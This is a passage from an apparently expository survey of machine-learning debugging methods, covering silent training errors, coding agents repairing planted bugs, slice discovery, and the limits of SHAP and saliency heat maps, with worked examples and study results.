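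Few such rules hold everywhere, so TrainCheck also has to learn when each one applies. For every proposed rule, it sorts the relevant cases in the logs into a set P that obeys the rule and a set F that breaks it. It then looks for a condition c such that

c is true for every case in P and false for every case in F

If it finds a condition c, it keeps the rule and applies it only where c is true. If one condition cannot cover all of P, it divides P into groups and looks for a condition for each. If this also fails, it discards the rule.

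TrainCheck catches the BLOOM bug with the rule that a layer's weights should be identical on different GPUs. In the logs of healthy runs, only one case in 39 obeyed this rule, because the software splits most layers across GPUs. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. In a simplified example, Jiang and colleagues list three facts about a case that obeys the rule: the layer is not split, its weights are stored on a GPU, and the two records come from different GPUs. The second fact is also true of every case that breaks the rule, so TrainCheck drops it. The other two distinguish the cases that obey the rule from those that break it, so TrainCheck learns that unsplit layers must have the same weights on every GPU. A healthy run on two GPUs was enough to learn this.

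Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, 14 of which were not among the 88 they had studied. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. The methods that monitored loss, accuracy and gradients together detected only two. The broken rule identified the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight. One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early, and the other affected how the program saved the model.

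On programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Its alarms can still take some work to read. For one real bug, it reported 100 broken rules, 48 of which were irrelevant, such as a rule requiring the program to call a function it didn't need. The programs TrainCheck learns from also have to use the same features as the program being tested. One error involved a type of layer that appeared in only one of 15 available tutorials.

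Someone writing a new kind of network may not have a healthy training run to learn from. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) offers 18 fixed checks that need only the model and one batch of data. One check replaces an example in the batch and tests whether the outputs for the other examples change, which they normally should not. On 191 models from families not used in its development, the tool detected 78% of planted bugs, usually in about a second. Checking that a network can memorise a single batch, as is commonly advised, detected 22%.

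The tool did much worse on real bugs. Of 28 bugs collected from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, nine were silent. Gwardys judged that a tool that tests the model before training could catch only three of those nine, and three of the 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had published. Most of the others were in the training loop, the data handling, the framework or the communication between GPUs. The 78% is therefore weak evidence of how many of a team's own bugs the tool would catch.

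### Labels shifted by one row

A hypothetical data-handling bug shows what these tools can miss. A wildlife project trains a network to sort 50,000 photographs into ten equally common species. The photographs are in the order they were taken, and 80% show the same species as the next one. The loading code pairs each photograph with the next row's label, so one label in five is wrong. The program then shuffles the pairs, which hides the pattern but leaves the labels wrong.

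At the start, a network that gives every species the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Unless it memorises individual photographs, the best it can do is to give the true species a probability of 80% and divide the rest among the other nine. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, its loss is then

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln(0.2/9) ≈ 0.94

The loss therefore drops from 2.30 and levels off somewhere above 0.94, as it might on a fairly hard problem with correct labels. The validation photographs go through the same loading code, so even a network that identified every animal correctly would score only 80%. The developer may well attribute these results to some of the species looking alike.

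UMLAUT would find nothing wrong with the inputs, layers or settings. If the network began to memorise the wrong labels, the validation loss would rise while the training loss fell, and UMLAUT would warn of overfitting. The warning would describe the curves accurately, but its advice, such as adding dropout, would not fix the labels. TrainCheck would probably report nothing, since the calls happen in the right order, the arrays have the right shapes and the weights update. torchtest2 would also pass the model, because a network can memorise a batch of wrong labels as easily as a batch of right ones. Gwardys lists a similar real bug, in which a program shuffled inputs and labels independently, as one the tool cannot detect. The developer might see nothing odd in the layers with iNNspector either.

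The tools would do better if the shift left the last photograph without a label. The two arrays would then have different lengths, and either the program would crash or a rule about matching shapes could catch the problem. Otherwise, displaying 20 random photographs beside the labels the network receives would help. The chance that all 20 labels are correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This check would also reveal labels that people had entered wrongly, which is a fault in the data rather than the loading code.

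### Asking a language model for help

A developer can also describe the problem to a chatbot, which is not limited to a fixed set of rules. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight students with some machine learning experience debug a program with help from ChatGPT, which ran the small model GPT-4o mini. The program used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person had a high income. The researchers had planted three problems. The trees could grow complex enough to overfit, the program split the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first, and the data included far fewer people with high incomes than without.

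Two students solved all three problems, four solved two, and two solved one. These counts include some attempts that only partly worked. The researchers then scored each program on new data using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the high earners and wrongly labels fewer other people. The original program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse.

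Bo and colleagues classified each exchange by who was directing the work. The student led when asking about a specific idea, such as which settings matter most in a random forest, and ChatGPT led when the student asked what was wrong with the code and followed its suggestions. Four of the five best scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. But leading did not guarantee success. One student asked for code to standardise the inputs, which random forests do not need, and ChatGPT supplied it without a warning. Broad questions sometimes produced more than ten suggestions, and students struggled to choose among them.

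The students who led the diagnosis themselves may have done better because they already knew more, so the study doesn't establish that people should lead. Scores on a short machine learning quiz before the task correlated very strongly with the final results (r = 0.93), while students' ratings of their own experience did not. Every student used ChatGPT, so the study cannot measure how much it helped, and current models are far more capable. The finding that a chatbot's help depends on the user's mental model may hold up longer, since someone with a wrong hypothesis can get working code for an irrelevant fix.

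### Coding agents that repair training code

Coding agents can now take over the whole search, reading the files, running the training program and editing the code themselves. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, tested how well they do this on 22 working machine learning programs. An AI agent planted bugs in each one, and automated checks confirmed that the bugs harmed its performance or made it crash. A second agent then had to repair the program without seeing the original code or a list of the bugs. A full repair had to restore at least 99% of the original score and fix every bug, which a language model checked by comparing the code with a record of the planted changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had these results:

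| Bugs per program | Programs fully repaired, out of 22 | Average score, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 88.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 92.2% |
| 23–60 | 2 | 77.8% |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fully repaired only six of the programs with one bug, so agents have improved quickly at this task. But the results for several bugs are worse than we would expect from the single-bug result. If Opus 5.5 had a 95.5% chance of fixing each bug independently, it would fully repair 0.955¹⁰, or 63%, of the programs with ten bugs, but it repaired 14%. One likely reason is that the score recovers before all the bugs are gone, so the agent has little sign that anything is still wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully repaired seven of the ten-bug programs, more than twice as many as Opus 5.5, although its average score was lower, at 86.4%.

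The bugs that a language model rated as most realistic were also the hardest for the agents to fix. They were typically plausible choices that suited the dataset badly, such as discarding too many examples of one class, and they would not look like mistakes to someone reading the code. The agents could measure their progress only on validation data, which did not always reflect performance on the hidden test data.

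A restored score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the fault. Wu and colleagues had a better test for their planted bugs. They added each one separately to the clean program and measured the effect. A developer can test an agent's repair in a similar way, by undoing one edit at a time and retraining. If undoing an edit makes no difference, that edit may be unrelated to the failure. This test requires at least one training run per edit and cannot reveal bugs that the agent never touched.

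## Finding the inputs on which a model fails

A training program without bugs can still produce a model that fails on some kinds of input. Accuracy on a test set does not show which kinds, because it averages over all of them. Developers therefore divide the test data into slices, groups of inputs that share a describable property, and calculate an error rate for each.

The team with the pneumonia classifier was slicing its data when it sorted the images by hospital. Dividing them by diagnosis as well gives these error rates:

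| | Pneumonia | Healthy | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Second hospital | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Both hospitals | 11% | 18% | 15% |

A team that looked only at hospitals, or only at diagnoses, would see no error rate above 20%. The two slices that the classifier always gets wrong appear only when the team combines hospital and diagnosis. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) cites a real case, Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that three commercial image classifiers did worst on women with darker skin.

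This kind of slicing only works if someone has recorded the relevant property. The team knew which hospital each image came from, but its data had no column for the scanner's mark. Several of the interfaces below are attempts to find slices that nobody has labelled.

### From a surprise to a hypothesis

In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues describe how data scientists develop mental models of an AI system. They treat this process as a form of sensemaking, in which people gather scattered observations and organise them into an account they can act on. Their framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment.

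Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched experts look for mistakes in a model that classifies text as positive or negative. One expert was surprised when it labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. A schema is a meaningful group of such cases, such as sentences where bad news follows good news. The expert hypothesised that the model would misclassify any sentence with a positive first half and a negative second half. In the assessment stage, the person judges what the behaviours found mean for the model as a whole, such as whether it is good enough to use. People do not always start with a surprise. When Rastogi and colleagues gave users a list of likely problem topics, the users went straight to building schemas from what they already knew about biased algorithms.

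Cabrera and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with both images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The workflow reflected their own reasoning, and they discovered and validated a variety of model behaviours. The study is reasonable evidence that the four stages describe how people work, but it does not show how much AIFinnity helped, which would require comparing its users with people doing the same task with a different tool.

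### Browsing and comparing errors

The simplest interfaces make it easier to look at individual mistakes. ModelTracker plots examples by the model's score and lets the developer open any of them from the plot. Before this, developers usually had to leave the model-building software to analyse errors. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (*ModelTracker*, 2015) found that practitioners who had the tool for six months used it often and throughout their work. In a controlled debugging experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools and their models performed no worse, though a preference is weaker evidence than better models would have been.

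Uber's *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compares models in pairs. A developer can select the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, called a symptom set. These inputs are useful because the first model's success suggests that the data contain enough information for a correct answer. A second view compares the symptom set with another group of inputs and ranks the features by how much they differ between the two. For the pneumonia classifier, this could have pointed to the hospital but not to the mark, which was not a recorded feature. Zhang and colleagues warn that a highly ranked feature may not be the cause, and that checking requires changing the model or its features and retraining.

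The What-If Tool, from Google, lets a developer change an input and rerun the model on it without writing code. It can also find the most similar input that received a different answer. To do this it adds up the differences between two inputs, a and b:

d(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / σᵢ + Σ qⱼ

The first sum covers numeric features, such as age, and divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation (σ) so that features on different scales count equally. The second sum covers categorical features on which a and b differ, such as occupation, and q is the probability that two examples from the dataset have the same value for that feature.

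Wexler and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone has a high income. It predicted a low income for a person with $3,411 in capital gains. The most similar person with a high predicted income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. A developer might conclude that capital gains lower the prediction. But when Wexler and colleagues changed the first person's gains to $20,000, the network's score for a high income rose from 0.336 to 0.991. Either comparison alone would have left the developer with a wrong mental model, but a plot of the score across the whole range of values explained both results. The network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income, while a value of zero, which 90% of people had, gave little indication either way.

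The tool has also exposed a fault in a working system. A researcher was using it to see how each feature affected a model's predictions, and noticed that the plot was completely flat for a feature they had expected to matter a great deal. A bug in the surrounding software had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model in use. The researcher found the bug only because they had a definite expectation to compare with the plot.

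### Tests that developers write

A developer who already expects a particular behaviour can write a test for it. For a program that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral, one test might require a neutral answer to "I am a garbage collector", which a Microsoft product labelled negative. Another might require the answer to stay the same when a person's name changes. CheckList, a 2020 tool, helps developers test language software this way, but according to Rastogi and colleagues, it has no way to help them discover behaviours they have not thought of.

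Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest (2022) adds a language model that proposes tests. The user starts with a few tests, and the language model writes similar ones. The user discards any that make no sense, marks whether the tested system passed the others, and sorts them into topics. The language model then uses this feedback to propose more tests, and the cycle repeats. A user can start from one odd answer and find dozens of related ones within minutes.

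*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. Rastogi and colleagues report that users in earlier studies found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. These ranges are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a tenfold one.

Rastogi and colleagues extended the tool into AdaTest++, which also let users request particular tests in ordinary language, with templates based on the experts' strategies. Six practitioners, most of them with experience of machine learning, used it for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's classifier, and three tested a question-answering program that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The participants found about 0.8 failures per minute, although their task was broader than in the earlier studies. The tool's language model wrote 80%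 of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the question-answering program. Current models would probably propose better tests, but the systems being tested would also make fewer simple mistakes.

Counting failures is a poor way to judge what a user has learned about a model. Twenty sentences on which the model fails may all expose the same fault, and the count doesn't show how often real users write such sentences. Some participants also collected only evidence that supported their hypotheses. Two suspected that the question-answering program was bad at simple arithmetic, and did not save the arithmetic questions it got right. Another asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning Mormons was enough to change the classifier's answer. Rastogi and colleagues note that participants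 in Cabrera and colleagues' study had also tended to fit evidence to hypotheses they already held.

### Slices that an algorithm finds

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of failures without labels for those groups and without a hypothesis from the developer. They first convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Many tools use CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. It converts both into lists of 512 numbers, so a photograph of a dog in snow has an embedding close to that of the words "a dog in snow". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, u and v:

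similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The algorithm then sorts the inputs into clusters. Domino (2022) and PlaneSpot (2023) use the model's errors as well as the embeddings, so some clusters consist mainly of similar-looking images that the model gets wrong.

Finally, a person or a language model has to describe each cluster. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company testing a model for self-driving cars. A folder of misread photographs is of little use by itself, but once someone has described the group as "stop signs in snow", the company can collect more photographs of snowy roads or delay the release in places where it snows. If the description is wrong, this effort is wasted, and extra training on snow could even make the model worse on other roads.

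### Slices that fail by chance

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on every kind of input, so there are no weak slices to find. A team divides 10,000 test inputs into 200 slices of 50. Each slice contains five errors on average, but some will contain more by chance. If X is the number of errors in a slice, the probability of ten or more errors, which is an observed error rate of at least 20%, is

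P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0245

The sum runs from k = 10 to k = 50, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 50. With 200 slices, the team should expect 200 × 0.0245, or about five, to have a measured error rate at least twice the true one. The chance of at least one is over 99%. An interface that ranks slices by error rate will put these at the top, and a developer can probably think of a reason for each.

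Two hundred is a modest number of slices. A dataset that records ten properties with five possible values each has 50 slices based on one property and 1,125 based on two. Slice discovery makes it even more likely that a group will have a high error rate by chance, because the algorithm uses the errors to form the clusters, in effect choosing among a huge number of possible groups. The error rate within a cluster therefore poorly predicts the error rate on new inputs that fit the same description.

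The team would do better to keep the bar at ten errors and test each slice that reaches it on 50 new inputs than to raise the bar. A false alarm has a 2.45% chance of reaching ten errors again, so on average about 0.1 of the original five would remain. A slice with a true error rate of 25% has an 84% chance of reaching ten errors in each round, and a 70% chance of doing so in both. A higher bar, such as 15 errors out of 50, would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 1.5%, but a slice with a true error rate of 25% would reach it only a quarter of the time. Retesting takes a moderate amount of extra work, since only a few slices need new inputs, although another 50 may be hard to find for a rare slice.

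### Whether the hypotheses hold up

Johnson and colleagues ran such a check on hypotheses people had formed from slices. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices of photographs. For comparison, the researchers drew another 20 sets randomly from the photographs in which the model had missed the object.

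Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 of these sets, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 photographs at a time, with red borders around the failures, and wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, which produced 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might match the description, checked the matches by hand and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy on that object. The results cover only 136 hypotheses, because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each of the other 44.

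| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the user's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, while the difference between PlaneSpot and the random failures could have been chance. Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four was wrong. The test was also noisy. If a model is right on 60% of a large group of photographs, its measured accuracy on 15 of them has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the researchers probably accepted some false hypotheses and rejected some true ones. They also took the extra photographs from the same collection, so the study doesn't show how well the hypotheses would hold for photographs from another camera or country.

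Earlier work often judged slice discovery by coherence, meaning how easily a person can find a description that fits most of a slice. In this study, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Hypotheses whose descriptions fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot.

Suppose a model misses the skis in 30% of all photographs of skis, and also in 30% of the 200 photographs taken from a chairlift. An algorithm that looks for similar failures could return 20 of the 60 chairlift photographs in which the model missed the skis. Anyone who saw them would say that the model fails on photographs taken from a chairlift. That description fits all 20, but the model does no worse on chairlift photographs than on others. To find this out, the developer would also need to see the 140 chairlift photographs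 in which the model found the skis.

Students also disagreed about how to describe the same slice. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of them, all three descriptions were different. A team might benefit from this disagreement, because several people would produce more hypotheses to test than one, but it also means that a developer can't assume a slice has a single meaning. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should let users test a hypothesis immediately and should look for counterexamples, since most existing tools retrieve the inputs most similar to those that already support the hypothesis.

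### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can now do much of the describing. VibE, a system from Apple for analysing computer vision models, uses them at several points. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) first interviewed seven engineers and found that they seldom tested their hypotheses about errors. The engineers usually went straight to changing the model or the data, partly because testing took so much work. One described spending an hour or two picking out images by hand to see whether they shared a problem.

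VibE sorts images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings. LLaVA-NeXT writes a caption for every image, and GPT-4o summarises each cluster's captions in up to 15 words. To suggest what might be going wrong in a cluster, VibE gives the language model captions for the ten images with the worst results and the ten with the best, and asks for ten concepts that are more typical of the worst group. It then ranks the concepts by the probability that a randomly chosen image from the worst group is closer to the concept, according to CLIP, than one from the best group. A score of 0.5 means the concept separates the two groups no better than guessing.

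This score is easy to overrate. With only ten images in each group, a concept unrelated to the errors will often score well above or below 0.5 by chance. If all ten suggestions were unrelated to the errors and to one another, the best of them would still score about 0.7 on average. The language model also generated the concepts from captions of the same 20 images, which should push the scores up further. The ranking is a sensible way to decide which concepts to investigate first, but it doesn't test whether a concept matters.

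VibE's search function offers a better test. The engineer types in a concept, VibE finds matching images across the whole dataset, and a chart compares the model's results on those images with its results on the rest, with confidence intervals. One engineer used this on a model that generates views of a 3D object from a single picture. A cluster of containers had high error rates, and VibE suggested "objects with holes or cutouts". The engineer narrowed this to plant pots with drainage holes, and the search returned 22 objects, only seven of them from the original cluster. The 22 had significantly higher errors than the dataset as a whole. The errors on the 15 objects outside the cluster would have been the most informative result, because the idea did not come from those objects.

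The engineer also found that without the seven pots, the cluster was no longer significantly worse than average, and concluded that the pots explained its errors. This inference is weaker, because removing some of the worst examples from any group improves its average, and a smaller group is less likely to differ significantly from the rest. The confidence intervals are also not adjusted for how many clusters and concepts someone has already tried.

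Six engineers tried VibE in these case studies, two for each of three kinds of model. Five of them formed hypotheses from the generated summaries, and all six found the system valuable, especially for searching and for checking ideas. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many of the hypotheses were correct, so the results can't be compared with Domino's 73%. They also found that CLIP handled negation and numbers badly, so a search for people "not wearing a hat" could return the wrong images. Newer models than VibE's would probably write better captions and make fewer mistakes of this kind, but engineers would still need to test each description on images that were not used to produce it.

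A correct description of the inputs on which a model fails may not identify the cause. One engineer used VibE to examine an object detector and found that it did badly on fruit in markets. The main problem was that the labels sometimes marked each banana separately and sometimes a whole pile, so the detector could give a reasonable answer and still be counted as wrong. Adding more photographs with the same inconsistent labels would not have helped.

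Slices also cannot separate things that occur together. An engineer interviewed by Yuan and colleagues looked at every burger photograph on which a food detector scored badly. All of them also contained other food, such as bread or side dishes, and the engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither had caused the errors. Editing the images is one way to find out. *Designing for Friction* (Mohammadzadeh, 2026) describes an interface in which users cover part of an image, compare the model's new caption with the old one, and arrange the results on a canvas with notes about their hypotheses. An engineer could cover the fries in the burger photographs and leave the bread, then do the reverse.

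## Feature attributions and how developers read them

Feature attribution methods score every part of an input, such as a pixel in an image or an entry on a loan application, by how much it contributed to one output. Developers can use them without already suspecting a particular part of the input, unlike an engineer who covers the fries in a burger photograph to test their effect. Developers usually see the scores as a bar chart or, for images, as a heat map.

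"Contributed" can mean several things, and each method measures a different one. A developer who doesn't know what the scores measure can easily misjudge how the model would treat other inputs.

### Sharing out credit with Shapley values

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) treats the features as members of a team and divides the model's score among them. The rule for dividing it comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games in 1953. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all other features take values typical of the training data. If there are n features, the credit for feature i is

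φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output from adding i to S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly those in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when i is revealed to the model, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

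Ten features form 1,024 sets, and each additional feature doubles that number, so SHAP software usually estimates the credits from a sample of sets. For images, it hides groups of pixels instead of single ones.

For example, a loan model might have an average score of 0.2. Revealing an applicant's income always raises the score by 0.4, to 0.6 if only income is revealed, so income gets a credit of 0.4. Revealing how long the applicant has been in their job always adds 0.3, so that feature gets 0.3. If someone adds an exact copy of the income column under another name, revealing either copy first still adds 0.4, but revealing the other afterwards adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.2.

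The two copies together still have a credit of 0.4, but each looks half as important as income did before. Length of employment now ranks first in the chart, although the model's dependence on it hasn't changed. A developer who removed one copy to test its importance might be misled again, because the model could get the same information from the other.

The even split also depends on how the software fills in hidden features. If it takes into account that the two columns always match, each gets 0.2 even when the model never uses one of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version of SHAP can give large credits to completely irrelevant features. If the software fills in each hidden feature independently, a column that the model ignores gets zero and its copy gets the full 0.4. Developers need to know which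 version they are using to tell whether a credit of 0.2 means that the model uses a column.

Retraining can also change the ranking, because equally accurate models may rely on different copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which includes a computer-checked proof, shows that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking must place the copy a model relies on above the other, but a stable ranking must stay the same for a model that relies on the other copy. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the two copies unranked, which makes it incomplete.

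This matters even when the features are not exact copies. For boosted decision trees, a common type of model for tabular data, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the credits of two features with correlation ρ, although it adjusts this formula to fit its experiments. At a correlation of 0.9, the unadjusted ratio is about 5, so one feature can look about five times as important as the other largely because of an accident of training.

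### Heat maps from gradients

The calculation that produces the gradient during training can also measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a class, such as "bird". A gradient saliency map colours each pixel by the size of this effect. A tiny change in the brightest areas would alter the score most, but these may not be the areas a person would need to recognise a bird. If the network already assigns nearly all the probability to one class, a tiny change to any pixel may have almost no effect.

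Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and several methods try to improve on them. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients gradually turns a baseline, often a black image, into the real image and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network. LIME makes many random changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Researchers also apply attribution to features inside a network, which the section on internal activations covers.

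### Models whose parts can be plotted

A developer can sometimes avoid the need for a separate explanation by choosing a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM gives each feature a function of its own and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The functions can curve in any way that fits the data. Because each one involves a single feature, the developer can plot it, and the plots together are the whole model. Anyone can work out the model's score for an applicant by reading the height of each plot at the applicant's value and adding these heights to the constant b. For a yes-or-no question, a final step converts this total into a probability.

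For a GAM, SHAP's credit for a feature is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. The bar chart therefore gives the developer one point from each curve. In the census example from the What-If Tool, a curve for capital gains would have shown that small and large gains had opposite effects, which the credit for one person with small gains could not have shown.

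A basic GAM cannot learn that one feature matters only in combination with another. GAMs are also a poor fit for raw images, where a single pixel carries little meaning on its own. They do not solve the problem of duplicate features either, because training can split an effect between two identical columns in any proportion without changing predictions.

### Faults that heat maps reveal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted known faults in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods would show them. They first created a shortcut in the training data by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

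The heat maps highlighted the background. They scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map, where 1 means identical. This comparison was lenient, because the reference map was based on the same method's map of an empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

Wrong labels were much harder to see. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the heat maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps' similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would have had little chance of spotting the wrong labels from them.

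To simulate a fault in the model itself, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working backwards from the last layer. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Maps from these methods can therefore look sensible while showing almost nothing about what the later layers have learned.

The last test gave a network trained on ordinary photographs the wrong kind of input, small pictures of clothing. Some methods produced maps that looked like those from a network trained on clothing, but the pixel rankings for the two networks were mostly very different. People judge a heat map largely by its overall shape, so they would probably not notice the difference.

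Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of heat map, and 1 or 2 for a model trained on wrong labels. Testers mostly rejected the model trained on wrong labels because of its predictions, not its heat maps. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median was 2 or 3. Most testers noticed that its heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Every tester saw heat maps, so the study cannot show whether the maps helped them.

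### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help someone notice a shortcut they weren't already looking for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, for example, they added tags to images from other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the tagged class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10% of the time.

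When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, even for normal networks. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
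| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, a bright patch on the tag was almost no evidence that the network used the tag, possibly because a tag is a sharp, high-contrast shape that could stand out in a heat map whatever the network has learned. A developer who sees a highlighted mark should therefore erase it from the image and check whether the network's answer changes.

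A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, most methods produced maps for the network that used the tag that were only about 0.35 to 0.39 similar to those for the normal network. By the study's rule of thumb, this is weak similarity, so the shortcut was associated with different maps. But a developer normally has no second network to compare with, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag. The blurred background was harder still to detect, and the methods struggled to reveal it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

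The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those not warned, the median rating of a model with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, including SmoothGrad. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the model.

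Among people who knew about the possible shortcuts, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a set of tagged photographs. It works best for confirming a suspicion, because the user has to think of the tag before collecting the examples.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It used a measure that can compare all types of explanation. A score like this can show that an explanation contains useful information, but only a user study can show whether a developer would notice it.

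### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

Heat maps may be more useful when developers can compare many of them and look up what a good model should be using. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, built an interface that let developers do both for a bird classifier, with SmoothGrad heat maps, a table of the classifier's errors and a page on how experts recognise each bird. Crowd workers had described what the heat maps highlighted, so the interface could list how often the model used "cactus" or "water" when it predicted a given species.

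Eighteen machine learning practitioners each spent an hour looking for faults in a classifier for ten species. The researchers had chosen the training images to cause trouble. Every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, for example, and every pine grosbeak was a red male, although the females are yellow. On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with a suitable correction, and some found as many as seven. Several of their corrections were quite specific, such as splitting male and female pine grosbeaks into separate classes. (Other tools let developers correct a model by editing its explanations, as the next section describes.)

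The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these faults people would have found from the photographs and errors alone. The researchers also steered participants towards four particular failures later in the session. The published plots omit three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, because they did not want to use the model's features for debugging or were looking for other kinds of problem.

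Participants rarely considered that the model might be right for the wrong reason unless the researchers prompted them. They usually started from the table of errors, which gave them no reason to examine a species that the model classified well. Some also assumed that anything a heat map highlighted in a correctly classified image was a sensible feature. Both habits would have kept a developer from noticing that the pneumonia classifier relied on the scanner's mark. The word lists helped some participants notice this kind of fault, because "water" is obviously a poor reason to classify a bird as a duck.

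One participant saw a few images, decided that the model relied too much on colour, and then looked for more images that supported this. They never established which colours and species were affected or looked for other faults.

### What an attribution cannot tell a developer

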